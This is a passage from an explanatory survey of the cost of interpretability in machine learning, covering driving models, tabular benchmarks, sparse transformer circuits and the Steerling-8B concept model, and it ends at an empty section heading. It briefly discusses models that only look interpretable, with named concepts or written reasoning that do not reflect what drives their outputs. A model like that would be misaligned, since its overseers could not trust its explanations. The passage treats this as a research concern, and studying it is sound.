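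Later work replaced the hand-written rules with learned ones. In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) put a layer of human-defined concepts inside a network that predicts steering and the gap a driver keeps from the car ahead. They report performance competitive with unnamed visual features. They propose using the concepts to tell whether a driver changed the gap because of something in the scene or because the driver's preference changed. This depends on a complete list of concepts, since a driver reacting to something missing from the list would seem to have changed preference.

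By 2026, researchers were looking for concepts inside large driving models instead of restricting the models to a short list. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper then shows which features raised or lowered the score of each candidate trajectory. Changing some features improved the driving without retraining, which is evidence that they affect the output. But people have to interpret the features after training, so their names are less reliable than those of DeepDriving's distances.

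Researchers at MIT and Motional, an autonomous vehicle company, have applied concept-based explanations to a real self-driving car. MIT News describes their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, as translating a deep learning model's reasoning into concepts, which Motional suggests displaying on a dashboard. This approach lets engineers keep a capable planner without rebuilding it around 13 numbers. But a concept displayed alongside a planner needs the same test as one inside a bottleneck, which is whether changing the concept changes the planned path.

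## Must a model give up accuracy to be interpretable?

In tests by Koh and colleagues, a concept bottleneck made a model worse at identifying birds but no worse at grading knee X-rays. Both results make sense if we treat interpretability as a constraint on training, because a constraint can either increase or reduce a model's errors.

### What a constraint does to error

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid defining interpretability by assuming only that somebody has judged which of the available models are interpretable, and that training has to choose from those. Because the interpretable models are a subset of the available models, this restriction can raise the lowest achievable training error or leave it unchanged, but can't reduce it. It can either raise or lower the error on new data.

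Suppose we want to predict whether a driver will brake. The driver brakes in 80% of scenes with a pedestrian ahead and in 20% of scenes without one, and nothing else affects braking. A flexible model memorises recordings of past scenes and, in a new scene, predicts that the driver will do what they did in the most similar recording. A readable model uses the rule "the driver brakes if there is a pedestrian ahead".

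| Model | Error on the recordings | Error on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorises the recordings | 0% | 32% |
| One-line rule | 20% | 20% |

The rule is wrong whenever the driver does the less usual thing, which is 20% of the time. The memorising model is wrong when the driver does the less usual thing in exactly one of the two scenes, the recorded one or the new one, which is 32% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). The memorising model has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidents of the recordings that don't recur.

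Dziugaite and colleagues divide the error on new data into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model that training is allowed to choose. Estimation error is the extra error from failing to find that model with limited data. In the example, the approximation error is 20% in both cases, because a flexible model could also represent the rule. The estimation error is 12 percentage points for the memorising model and zero for the rule.

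Now suppose the driver also brakes for cyclists. A quarter of the scenes contain a cyclist but no pedestrian, and the driver brakes in 80% of those. The rule has no term for cyclists, so its error is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%. The memorising model's error is still 32%, provided that similar scenes contain the same kinds of road user. The constraint now adds 3 percentage points of error. A slightly longer rule, "the driver brakes for pedestrians and cyclists", would bring the error back to 20%, so the extra error comes from choosing too narrow a set of readable models.

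More data would help the flexible model. With many recordings of each kind of scene, it could go by what the driver usually did and approach an error of 20%, while the pedestrian-only rule would stay at 35%. In general, the standard bound on estimation error that Dziugaite and colleagues use shrinks in proportion to

√(capacity / number of examples)

where capacity measures how many different patterns a class of models can fit. Four times as many examples halve the bound. With enough data, a constraint no longer does much to prevent overfitting, but any approximation error it causes remains.

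### Why a simple model may be among the best

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) describes the trade-off as arising only when no accurate model is interpretable. Choosing an interpretable model then means losing some accuracy. Rudin and others argue that such cases are uncommon for tables of data about people, because the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, is usually very large.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define this set exactly, as every model f for which

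error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

where the errors are on the training data and θ is a small margin. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to this set.

A large Rashomon set doesn't automatically contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which it does. For example, suppose a wiggly curve relates braking force to distance. A smoother curve probably runs close to it and gives almost the same forces. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include every curve that close to the wiggly one, it includes the smooth one too. The argument requires simple models to approximate complex ones well, which is plausible for curves but much less so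 for a network that has to find a pedestrian in raw pixels.

Semenova and colleagues connect large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine the recorded outcome. For example, two very similar people may leave prison and only one may be arrested again. A simple calculation shows part of the reason. If each correct label has a probability ρ of being flipped, a model with error e on the correct labels has an error of

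ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

on the noisy ones. Suppose a complex model is always right about the correct labels and a simple one is wrong 5% of the time. With 20% noise, their errors are 20% and 23%. With 40% noise, they are 40% and 41%, so the simple model now falls within a margin of 0.01.

The practical effect depends on the source of the noise. If the outcome itself is partly random, the simple model makes only one extra mistake per hundred predictions. But if clerks entered 40% of the outcomes wrongly, the simple model is still wrong about five more people in every hundred, although the gap looks smaller when measured against the bad records. Semenova and colleagues mention both sources and cite estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

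They also describe how noise can lead an analyst to a simpler model:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. For a model that is wrong a fraction e of the time, the variance is e(1 − e), so it rises from 0.09 at 10% error to 0.21 at 30%.
2. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data, so complex models overfit more.
3. The analyst notices this on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees.
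4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are close to the best one, so an even simpler model is more likely to do well.

Semenova and colleagues proved the last step for decision trees under certain assumptions and checked it on 19 datasets, using trees and linear models. The Rashomon ratio fell as the models became more complex. In another experiment, they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and found that the number of good trees of a fixed depth rose on average as the noise increased. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. The results are a good reason to look for a readable model when the data are noisy, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

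### Breiman and Hoadley

The disagreement goes back at least to 2001. Leo Breiman was a statistician who helped create CART, a widely used method for building decision trees, and later invented random forests, which combine many trees. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) named the Rashomon effect and described a "conflict between simplicity and accuracy", which Breiman labelled "Occam". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

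Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a published comment. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics had all performed equally well on test data, and adjusting for interactions between characteristics had not improved the results. His scorecard also did slightly better than a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception.

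Rudin (2025) returns to this exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* and sides with Hoadley. Rudin argues that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability often disappears for a reason Breiman had already identified, which is that a large number of good models will probably include a simple one.

Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow, because he seems to have judged all interpretable models by plain linear models and CART trees. A linear model has to change a person's predicted risk by the same amount for every extra year of age, but the risk of rearrest falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can represent this with a curve. CART chooses its splits one at a time and doesn't search for the best tree overall, which would have been impractical on a computer in 1984.

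A scorecard with 27 or more characteristics takes some effort to read, and Hoadley's evidence comes from one company's lending data. But Rudin reports a similar experience predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included dispatchers' notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Because power engineers could understand the simple model, their comments helped the team find problems in the data, which improved accuracy overall.

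Ramachandram and colleagues similarly write that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict when one considers the whole process of building a model, though earlier in the same report they include a version of the familiar trade-off curve.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin's argument is about noisy problems, where outcomes are partly random. Whether a photograph contains a chair isn't random, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language.

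The theory helps explain why. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when a class of models can get nearly everything right, its estimation error may shrink in proportion to capacity / examples, rather than to the square root of that ratio. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a flexible class with a capacity of 100 that can reach almost zero error has an estimation error bound of 100/10,000 = 0.01. A readable class with a capacity of 10 that can't get close to zero error has a bound of √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.03, plus its approximation error. In such a case, the readable class may have no advantage even in avoiding overfitting.

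The kind of input matters as well as the noise. Breiman describes a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency to predict whether a chemical compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, which records the weights of the compound's fragments. The answer isn't random, yet a decision tree achieved 95% accuracy both for compounds with chlorine and for those without it. The tree could do this because the designers had researched what chlorine looks like in a spectrum and written 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the tree to choose from.

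Such questions are much harder to write for pixels. Concept bottlenecks are an attempt to do something similar for images, and tests of them provide some of the most direct measurements of how much accuracy is lost. The loss was a few percentage points in Koh and colleagues' bird tests, and more than 60 points in Alshami and colleagues' tests of yes-or-no bottlenecks with too few concepts.

Gambhir and colleagues give a more general argument from physics that readable models are less expressive. Their example is language, whose precise structure is unknown and highly complex. They argue that a model must be very expressive to capture that structure, and so can't also be readable. They illustrate the trade-off with a ranking of common models, which, like DARPA's notional curve, isn't a measurement. They warn readers not to treat the ranking as definitive because interpretability is subjective.

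This argument supports a claim about what readable models can represent, not about their accuracy. A model limited to simple sums loses no accuracy from that limit if the task needs only a simple sum. Gambhir and colleagues' practical advice is compatible with Rudin's. They suggest that the best scientific model is often the most interpretable one that is just expressive enough.

### Comparisons on tables of data

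The best evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from tabular data, in which each row is a case and each column is a meaningful fact about it, such as a person's age. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets. They searched widely for good settings, using 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" for tabular data. This refutes the belief that only a black box can be highly accurate, though a readable model may still be less accurate on some datasets.

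The systematic review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) covers 143 papers and 430 datasets. It found that neither type of model consistently outperformed the other on the most commonly reported measures. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more input variables, although their advantage narrowed over time. The effect of dataset size is expected in theory, because flexible models overfit less with more examples.

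But neural networks aren't always the strongest black boxes for tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) also tested XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. The table uses the paper's dataset labels and shows macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| Dataset | XGBoost | Ordinary neural network | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
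| AD | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

XGBoost beat the ordinary neural network on six of the seven datasets, so a readable model that matches a neural network may still perform worse than the best black box. XGBoost also beat the better of the two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a single decision tree, on all seven. The margin was 1.5 to 4.2 points on a 100-point scale for five datasets, and 9.8 and 19 points for the other two.

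The results also support Rudin's criticism of Breiman. On the CA dataset, someone who tried only logistic regression would conclude that interpretable models are far less accurate, but a single decision tree nearly closes the gap.

XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to find features people can interpret. It came within 0.4 points of XGBoost on GE, where the traditional readable models did worst, but was 6.4 points behind on CO. The paper classes XNNTab as fully interpretable. If it isn't, the same table shows a larger trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

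Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose predictive power means improvement over guessing, guessing is wrong 50% of the time, and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time. A simple model with 90% of that improvement is wrong 14% of the time, so it makes 40% more mistakes than the complex one. That increase might be acceptable for predicting which customers will leave a phone company, but not for detecting pedestrians.

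Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Their results show how much the choice of interpretable model matters, but not how much accuracy such a model gives up compared with a black box, because they didn't test any black boxes.

On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was in the group that ranked next. Plain linear models did worst. On the 79 datasets with a yes-or-no answer, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, naive Bayes, a simple method, was clearly behind, and the rest were hard to rank.

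There were also trade-offs among the readable models. Adding squares and products of the inputs to a linear model generally made it more accurate but also made the formula much longer. Symbolic regression became less competitive as the datasets grew, and giving it more time didn't help in further tests. Billa and colleagues suspect that its strong bias toward short formulas kept it from capturing finer patterns. This would be consistent with a constraint that prevents overfitting on small datasets but limits accuracy on large ones.

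### The cost of finding a readable model

A readable model can be as accurate as a black box but still take a long time to find. Billa and colleagues compared ordinary decision trees with optimal sparse trees, which come from a search for the best small tree. The optimal trees were much smaller, but they took about 100 times as long to train and were slightly less accurate.

On these datasets, a better search made trees easier to read but no more accurate, which complicates Rudin's explanation of why Breiman's trees predicted poorly. The comparison is an imperfect test of Rudin's view because the optimal method is designed to give up some accuracy for a smaller tree, and Billa and colleagues limited the depth of the ordinary trees too. Rudin also reports that modern methods can find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets, so a hundredfold increase in time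 may be acceptable.

Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which searching for an interpretable rule takes too long to be practical. Under a rule such as "brake if (pedestrian and near) or (red light and moving) or (car ahead and closing)", the car brakes if all the conditions in any one of the three groups hold. People can read such a rule easily. But no algorithm can reliably learn rules of this form in a time that stays manageable as the number of possible conditions grows, unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same. Most theorists believe they are different.

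Learning becomes manageable if the algorithm can write the rule as a list of requirements that must all be met. Each requirement takes one condition from each group, for example "pedestrian or red light or car ahead". The rule above has two conditions in each of three groups, so it becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 requirements. The algorithm doesn't know the groups in advance, so it has to consider every combination of three conditions. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 40 possible conditions and 40³ = 64,000 combinations, so the learned list may be far too long to read.

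The short rule and the long list can make exactly the same decisions. When they do, an accurate and readable model exists, but a developer may have to settle for an unreadable one because nobody can find the readable one in time. A large Rashomon set makes the search easier because it contains more good models, but the search can still take too long.

These drawbacks apply to training. Once trained, a simple model often runs faster. Gambhir and colleagues note that physicists turn complex models into simple ones for the systems that select particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, where decisions have to be very fast. A car would also benefit from a simple model, since it has to react quickly but can use a model that took days to train.

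### Why the studies disagree

Researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability. Kruschel and colleagues treat additive models as interpretable because of their form, and also examine the graphs the models produce. Billa and colleagues count the terms in a linear model or the nodes in a tree, and don't compare interpretability between different kinds of model. Schneider and Thomas, in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, count the features a model uses, the interactions between them, and the effects that change direction. For example, a braking force that rises and then falls as a pedestrian gets closer would make a model less interpretable by this measure.

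Other researchers ask people what they find understandable. *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* measured the trade-off for five common algorithms on four datasets through a user study. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) had people rate how well they understood each input feature. They then took the ten most informative features in a dataset and trained models on the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained other models on the five most informative features.

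The study tested this with two types of model on two datasets, one about phone customers who switch provider and one about smoking. Choosing understandable features changed accuracy only slightly, by between +0.2 and −1.5 percentage points. However, one of the two types of model was a random forest, which most researchers would call a black box. The features became easier to understand, but the way the model combined them did not. Only about 14 people rated how understandable each feature was, so the ratings were rough. On the phone data, people gave the worst rating to "partner", perhaps because they didn't know how the dataset recorded it.

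The choice of data matters at least as much as the measure. Researchers can often find a readable model that is nearly as accurate as any other for noisy tables of meaningful facts, but usually not for photographs.

A self-driving car faces both kinds of problem. Detecting a cyclist in a camera image has a definite answer and a raw input, so a readable model will probably perform much worse than a neural network. Predicting whether the cyclist will pull out is a noisy problem, and its inputs may be a few measurements such as speed, position and distance to the junction. The results on tabular data are a good reason to try a readable model for that step, as DeepDriving did when it passed 13 numbers to a short program. But those results come from predictions about separate cases, and a small loss of accuracy could matter more in a moving car, where errors build up.

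## What does interpretability cost in a language model?

Gambhir and colleagues gave language as their example of a task too complex for a readable model. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by scoring every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually measure performance by the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. The loss is 0.69 if p is always 50% and 1.39 if p is always 25%.

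Developers have tried to show the factors behind a language model's predictions by removing most of its connections, by adding named concepts to its computation, and by having it write out its reasoning. Removing connections takes a great deal of extra computing power. Adding named concepts takes much less but leaves part of the output unexplained. Written reasoning often makes answers more accurate, but it may leave out what influenced them.

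### Setting most connections to zero

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between layers of attention and layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number. In an ordinary, or "dense", transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a neuron may have thousands of inputs. Researchers suspect that these networks also spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts, which is called superposition.

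Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They used Python code to train small transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

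They then tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

One task was to close a quotation. In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task works as follows:

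1. The first layer of neurons turns the opening mark into two numbers. One, the "quote detector", is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the "quote type", is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the model reaches the end of the text, a later attention component looks back for a token with a positive quote detector, so most of its attention goes to the opening mark.
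3. The same component copies the quote type from the opening mark to the current position.
4. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

Suppose the opening mark has an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax function, which Kim and Canny also used, gives the mark a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 20) = 0.95. If the quote type is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the component outputs 0.95 or −0.95, which is enough to distinguish the two types.

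The complete circuit has 12 nodes (units) and 9 edges (connections). Gao and colleagues found that circuits for the 20 tasks were about 16 times smaller on average than those in a dense model with a similar loss. The model could still do a task with everything outside its circuit frozen, but removing only the circuit severely damaged its performance.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The team therefore predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as a simple one. In tests, the full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

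The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, so these are favourable examples. Each circuit took about a day of work. Even in the bracket model, the few channels in the circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team thought the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task.

### Why sparse models are so expensive

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. On a plot of loss against circuit size, the best available combinations form a curve called the frontier. Gao and colleagues plotted measurements, whereas DARPA's graph of the same idea was notional.

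Larger models have a better trade-off between capability and interpretability. Suppose a model keeps 10 million nonzero weights while its possible connections grow from 100 million to 1 billion. Training can then place those weights in ten times as many positions, and each neuron has fewer of them on average. In the experiments, enlarging a model this way lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Training on more text helped less, because it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

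The main drawback is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. One reason is that training still calculates an update for every weight, including those it then sets to zero. Better software could reduce the computation needed, but the team expects that networks with scattered zeros will never be nearly as efficient as dense ones. They therefore doubt that anyone will build a leading model this way.

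They also had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still described the size limit and the amount of computing required as unsolved problems. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the computing requirement "terrible" and says the team accepts the downside of having to train a new model because the circuits are so clean.

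Sparse models might help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges", small components that translate between its internal values and those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's internal representation of quote type from double to single, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and both tests used models with only four layers.

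### Does a small circuit describe the whole model?

Pruning finds a circuit that can do a task, but the full model might do the task differently. Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results and then looked for such differences. Pruning achieved a low loss even on a nonsense task. This suggests pruning can create a behaviour by choosing which units to freeze, rather than finding one the model already had.

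Drori also reports that important attention patterns in the full model can be missing from the pruned one, that a node can play different roles in the two, and that a circuit may not generalise to new inputs as the full model does. These findings weaken the evidence from small circuits that perform well on their own. They affect the bracket result less, because the mistake on long lists appeared in the full model.

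*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* examines individual weights on ordinary training text instead of task circuits. An automated system that uses a language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, then checks the account on new text. It explained 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse training therefore helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no account that passed the check.

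Other researchers are trying to find small circuits in models that are already trained, which would avoid the drawbacks of sparse training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) breaks a dense model's weights into sparse parts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Circuits found in these ways need the same checks. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compares dense and sparse models trained under matched conditions to study how the choice of method affects the conclusions.

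### Adding up concepts in Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, keeps its connections dense and makes only one stage of the computation readable. Its reported results come from Guide Labs, the company that developed it. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a platform that the company has built on the model.

The model first processes text through 32 ordinary transformer layers, which produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each position. Just before the final step, it divides h into three parts:

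h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a weighted sum of 33,732 named concepts, such as "Risk and Danger". An automated system chose these concepts and labelled the training text with them. The discovered part, u, is a weighted sum of 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. To shorten the explanation, the finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts at a time.

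The final step multiplies h by a list of weights W for each possible token and adds up the results. Because this step is linear, the token's score divides in the same way:

score = k·W + u·W + ε·W

For example, the score for "stock" might be 4.8, with 1.8 from known concepts, 2.4 from discovered concepts and 0.6 from the residual. The 1.8 is itself the sum of contributions from individual concepts, so a display could show "Investing and Capital Markets: 1.1" and "Risk and Danger: 0.7".

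The sum is exact for any choice of concepts because Guide Labs defines the residual as ε = h − k − u. If the concepts captured nothing useful, the residual would be larger and the sum would still be exact. The explanation's usefulness depends on how much of the score the concepts account for and whether their names are right.

On average, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the score in the finished model and the residual for 12.4%. In the example above, their share is (1.8 + 2.4)/4.8 = 87.5%. This measure counts known and discovered concepts together, and a model could reach 100% with discovered concepts alone, so it does not show how much of the output comes from concepts with names a person can read.

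The measure also ignores signs, so contributions that cancel out still count towards the concepts' share. If known concepts contributed 5, discovered concepts −5 and the residual 1, the concepts' share would be 10/11, or 91%, even though the final score equalled the residual. Such complete cancellation may be rare, but the average share does not rule it out.

Two further tests of the residual had mixed results. In Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, removing the residual after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Guide Labs trained a smaller model without any residual, its loss was much worse throughout. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing would score 25%, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with a residual. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual.

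### How much performance does Steerling-8B give up?

Guide Labs compared models with and without the concept stage, using both ordinary next-token models and diffusion models. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can predict several at once. The company concludes that adding the concept stage shifts the curve of performance against computation by a "small, fixed" amount, rather than causing a penalty that grows with scale.

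This offset is a change in how fast loss falls as computation increases. For ordinary models, loss fell roughly in proportion to C^−0.060, where C is the amount of computation, and adding concepts changed the exponent to −0.070. Ten times as much computation would therefore reduce the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. If both trends held exactly, models with concepts would eventually reach a lower loss than ordinary ones.

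Guide Labs doesn't make that prediction, because the smallest models probably distort the slope. The concept list is the same size in every model, so it took up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% of Steerling-8B. Small models with concepts therefore did unusually badly, which made the improvement at larger sizes look faster.

The evidence also covers a narrower range than the company's description of "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The matched comparisons used budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of these. The results give some reason to expect a modest penalty for interpretability at that size, but comparing Steerling-8B with a plain model trained on the same data and budget would be a much better test.

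Guide Labs instead compared Steerling-8B with models of similar size from other developers. The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks, along with three individual scores. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K has school maths problems, and MATH has harder ones.

| Model | Average | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 8.0 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 4.3 |
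| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 24.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 31.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 16.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 19.1 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is 6.2 points (about 11%) behind. That is a respectable result, because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But two weak models from 2023 and early 2024 lower the average, and Steerling-8B is almost 16 points behind the best of the six. All six date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison doesn't show how Steerling-8B would do against current models.

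The gap is also a poor measure of how much the concepts reduce performance, because training mistakes unrelated to them also lowered the model's scores. Guide Labs found that it had hidden too many tokens during much of the training, which reduced the model's MMLU score, and had included too little maths and code. Further training on a better mixture of text raised MMLU from 29.8 to 46.4 and GSM8K from 14.0 to 44.4.

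Guide Labs chose a diffusion model partly because such models are trained with some inputs missing, which it recommends for attribution. That choice may also have made the model worse than an ordinary language model, but the matched comparisons can't show whether it did because they compare one diffusion model with another.

### Does the model only look readable?

*Steerling-8B*, a short post on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the announcement, objects that training a model to produce readable concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts affecting its decisions. More generally, if training rewards a model for passing a check, passing it may no longer show what we wanted to know.

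The design partly addresses this objection, because the concepts contribute directly to every score. The company also tested whether strengthening a concept changed the text. Another language model rated how strongly each of 72 randomly chosen concepts appeared, from 0 to 2. The average rating rose from 0.03 without any change to 1.07 when the researchers added the concept to the model's internal values, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength.

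Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes, which raised the average to 1.25. This makes the concepts more useful for controlling the model, but weaker evidence of what explains its outputs. A model that has learned to write about risk when someone turns up "risk" doesn't necessarily rely on that concept when nobody intervenes.

The names could also be wrong. To check them, the company took the tokens that each known concept favours most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5. An earlier experiment with a smaller model shows why the usual benchmarks aren't enough. During training, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels. When it phased out this help completely, the rating stalled at about 2.6 instead of reaching 3.7. The concepts were much less meaningful, but performance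 on language tasks hardly changed, which is similar to leakage in a concept bottleneck.

In an outside test of Steerling-8B, Barbiero and colleagues checked whether the small input changes that affect a prediction also affect the scores of the model's named concepts. Their measure runs from 0, if the concepts cover all the relevant changes, to 1, if they cover none. It fell below 0.1 when they included the 500 or so most active named concepts. This is encouraging, though 500 concepts are too many for a person to follow, and the test left out the discovered concepts. When they kept only 16 concepts, the model's predictions got worse.

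The most important limit is that the model calculates the concepts only after 32 unreadable layers have done most of the computation. If someone asks for the capital of France, the display might show that a concept such as "European cities" raised the score of "Paris", but not how the earlier layers recalled the answer. It also wouldn't show that those layers had relied on something inappropriate, such as a stereotype, if they passed on only the conclusion. Guide Labs accepts that the model as a whole isn't understandable and promises only exact answers to particular questions about it.

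### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues make a stronger claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Their solution is to combine a readable model with an unrestricted one:

output = F(concepts) + r(input)

F is a simple function of named concepts, while the residual r can use anything in the input. If we train the two together, r may learn the easiest patterns, leaving F to contribute little to the output. Barbiero and colleagues therefore first train F without r, then train r to correct F's errors without changing F. They call this "isolation."

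They also want consistency, meaning that changing a concept has the same effect with and without the residual. For example, if removing the concept "round" lowers the readable model's score for "apple" by 0.5, it should lower the complete model's score by 0.5 too. Otherwise the residual could cancel the effect of a person's change to a concept.

They tested the idea by training small language models on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and 623 concepts. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one.

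Adding a residual closed most of this gap. The new design had the lowest perplexity of the four concept models, though it did not quite match the ordinary model. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off the residual, perplexity rose back to about the level of the restricted model. So the residual, which people can't read, was responsible for most of the improvement.

The new design keeps the concepts useful. Changing a concept had about two-thirds of the effect it had in the concept-only model, compared with only about a third in a model with an unrestricted residual. In the new design, the effect was the same whether the residual was on or off. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's argument, in earlier work on bird images, that a residual need not make the named concepts irrelevant. Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote the new theory.

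The claim that the trade-off is an artefact is therefore true only in a limited sense. A model can be as expressive as an ordinary network and still contain a readable part that behaves as described. But the theory includes a proof that concepts calculated from an input can't carry more information about the answer than the input does. If they carry less, either the predictions get worse or an unreadable part of the model has to supply the missing information. More concepts or better ones would help, but a list of 30,000 is much harder to read than a list of 600.

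### Reasoning written in words

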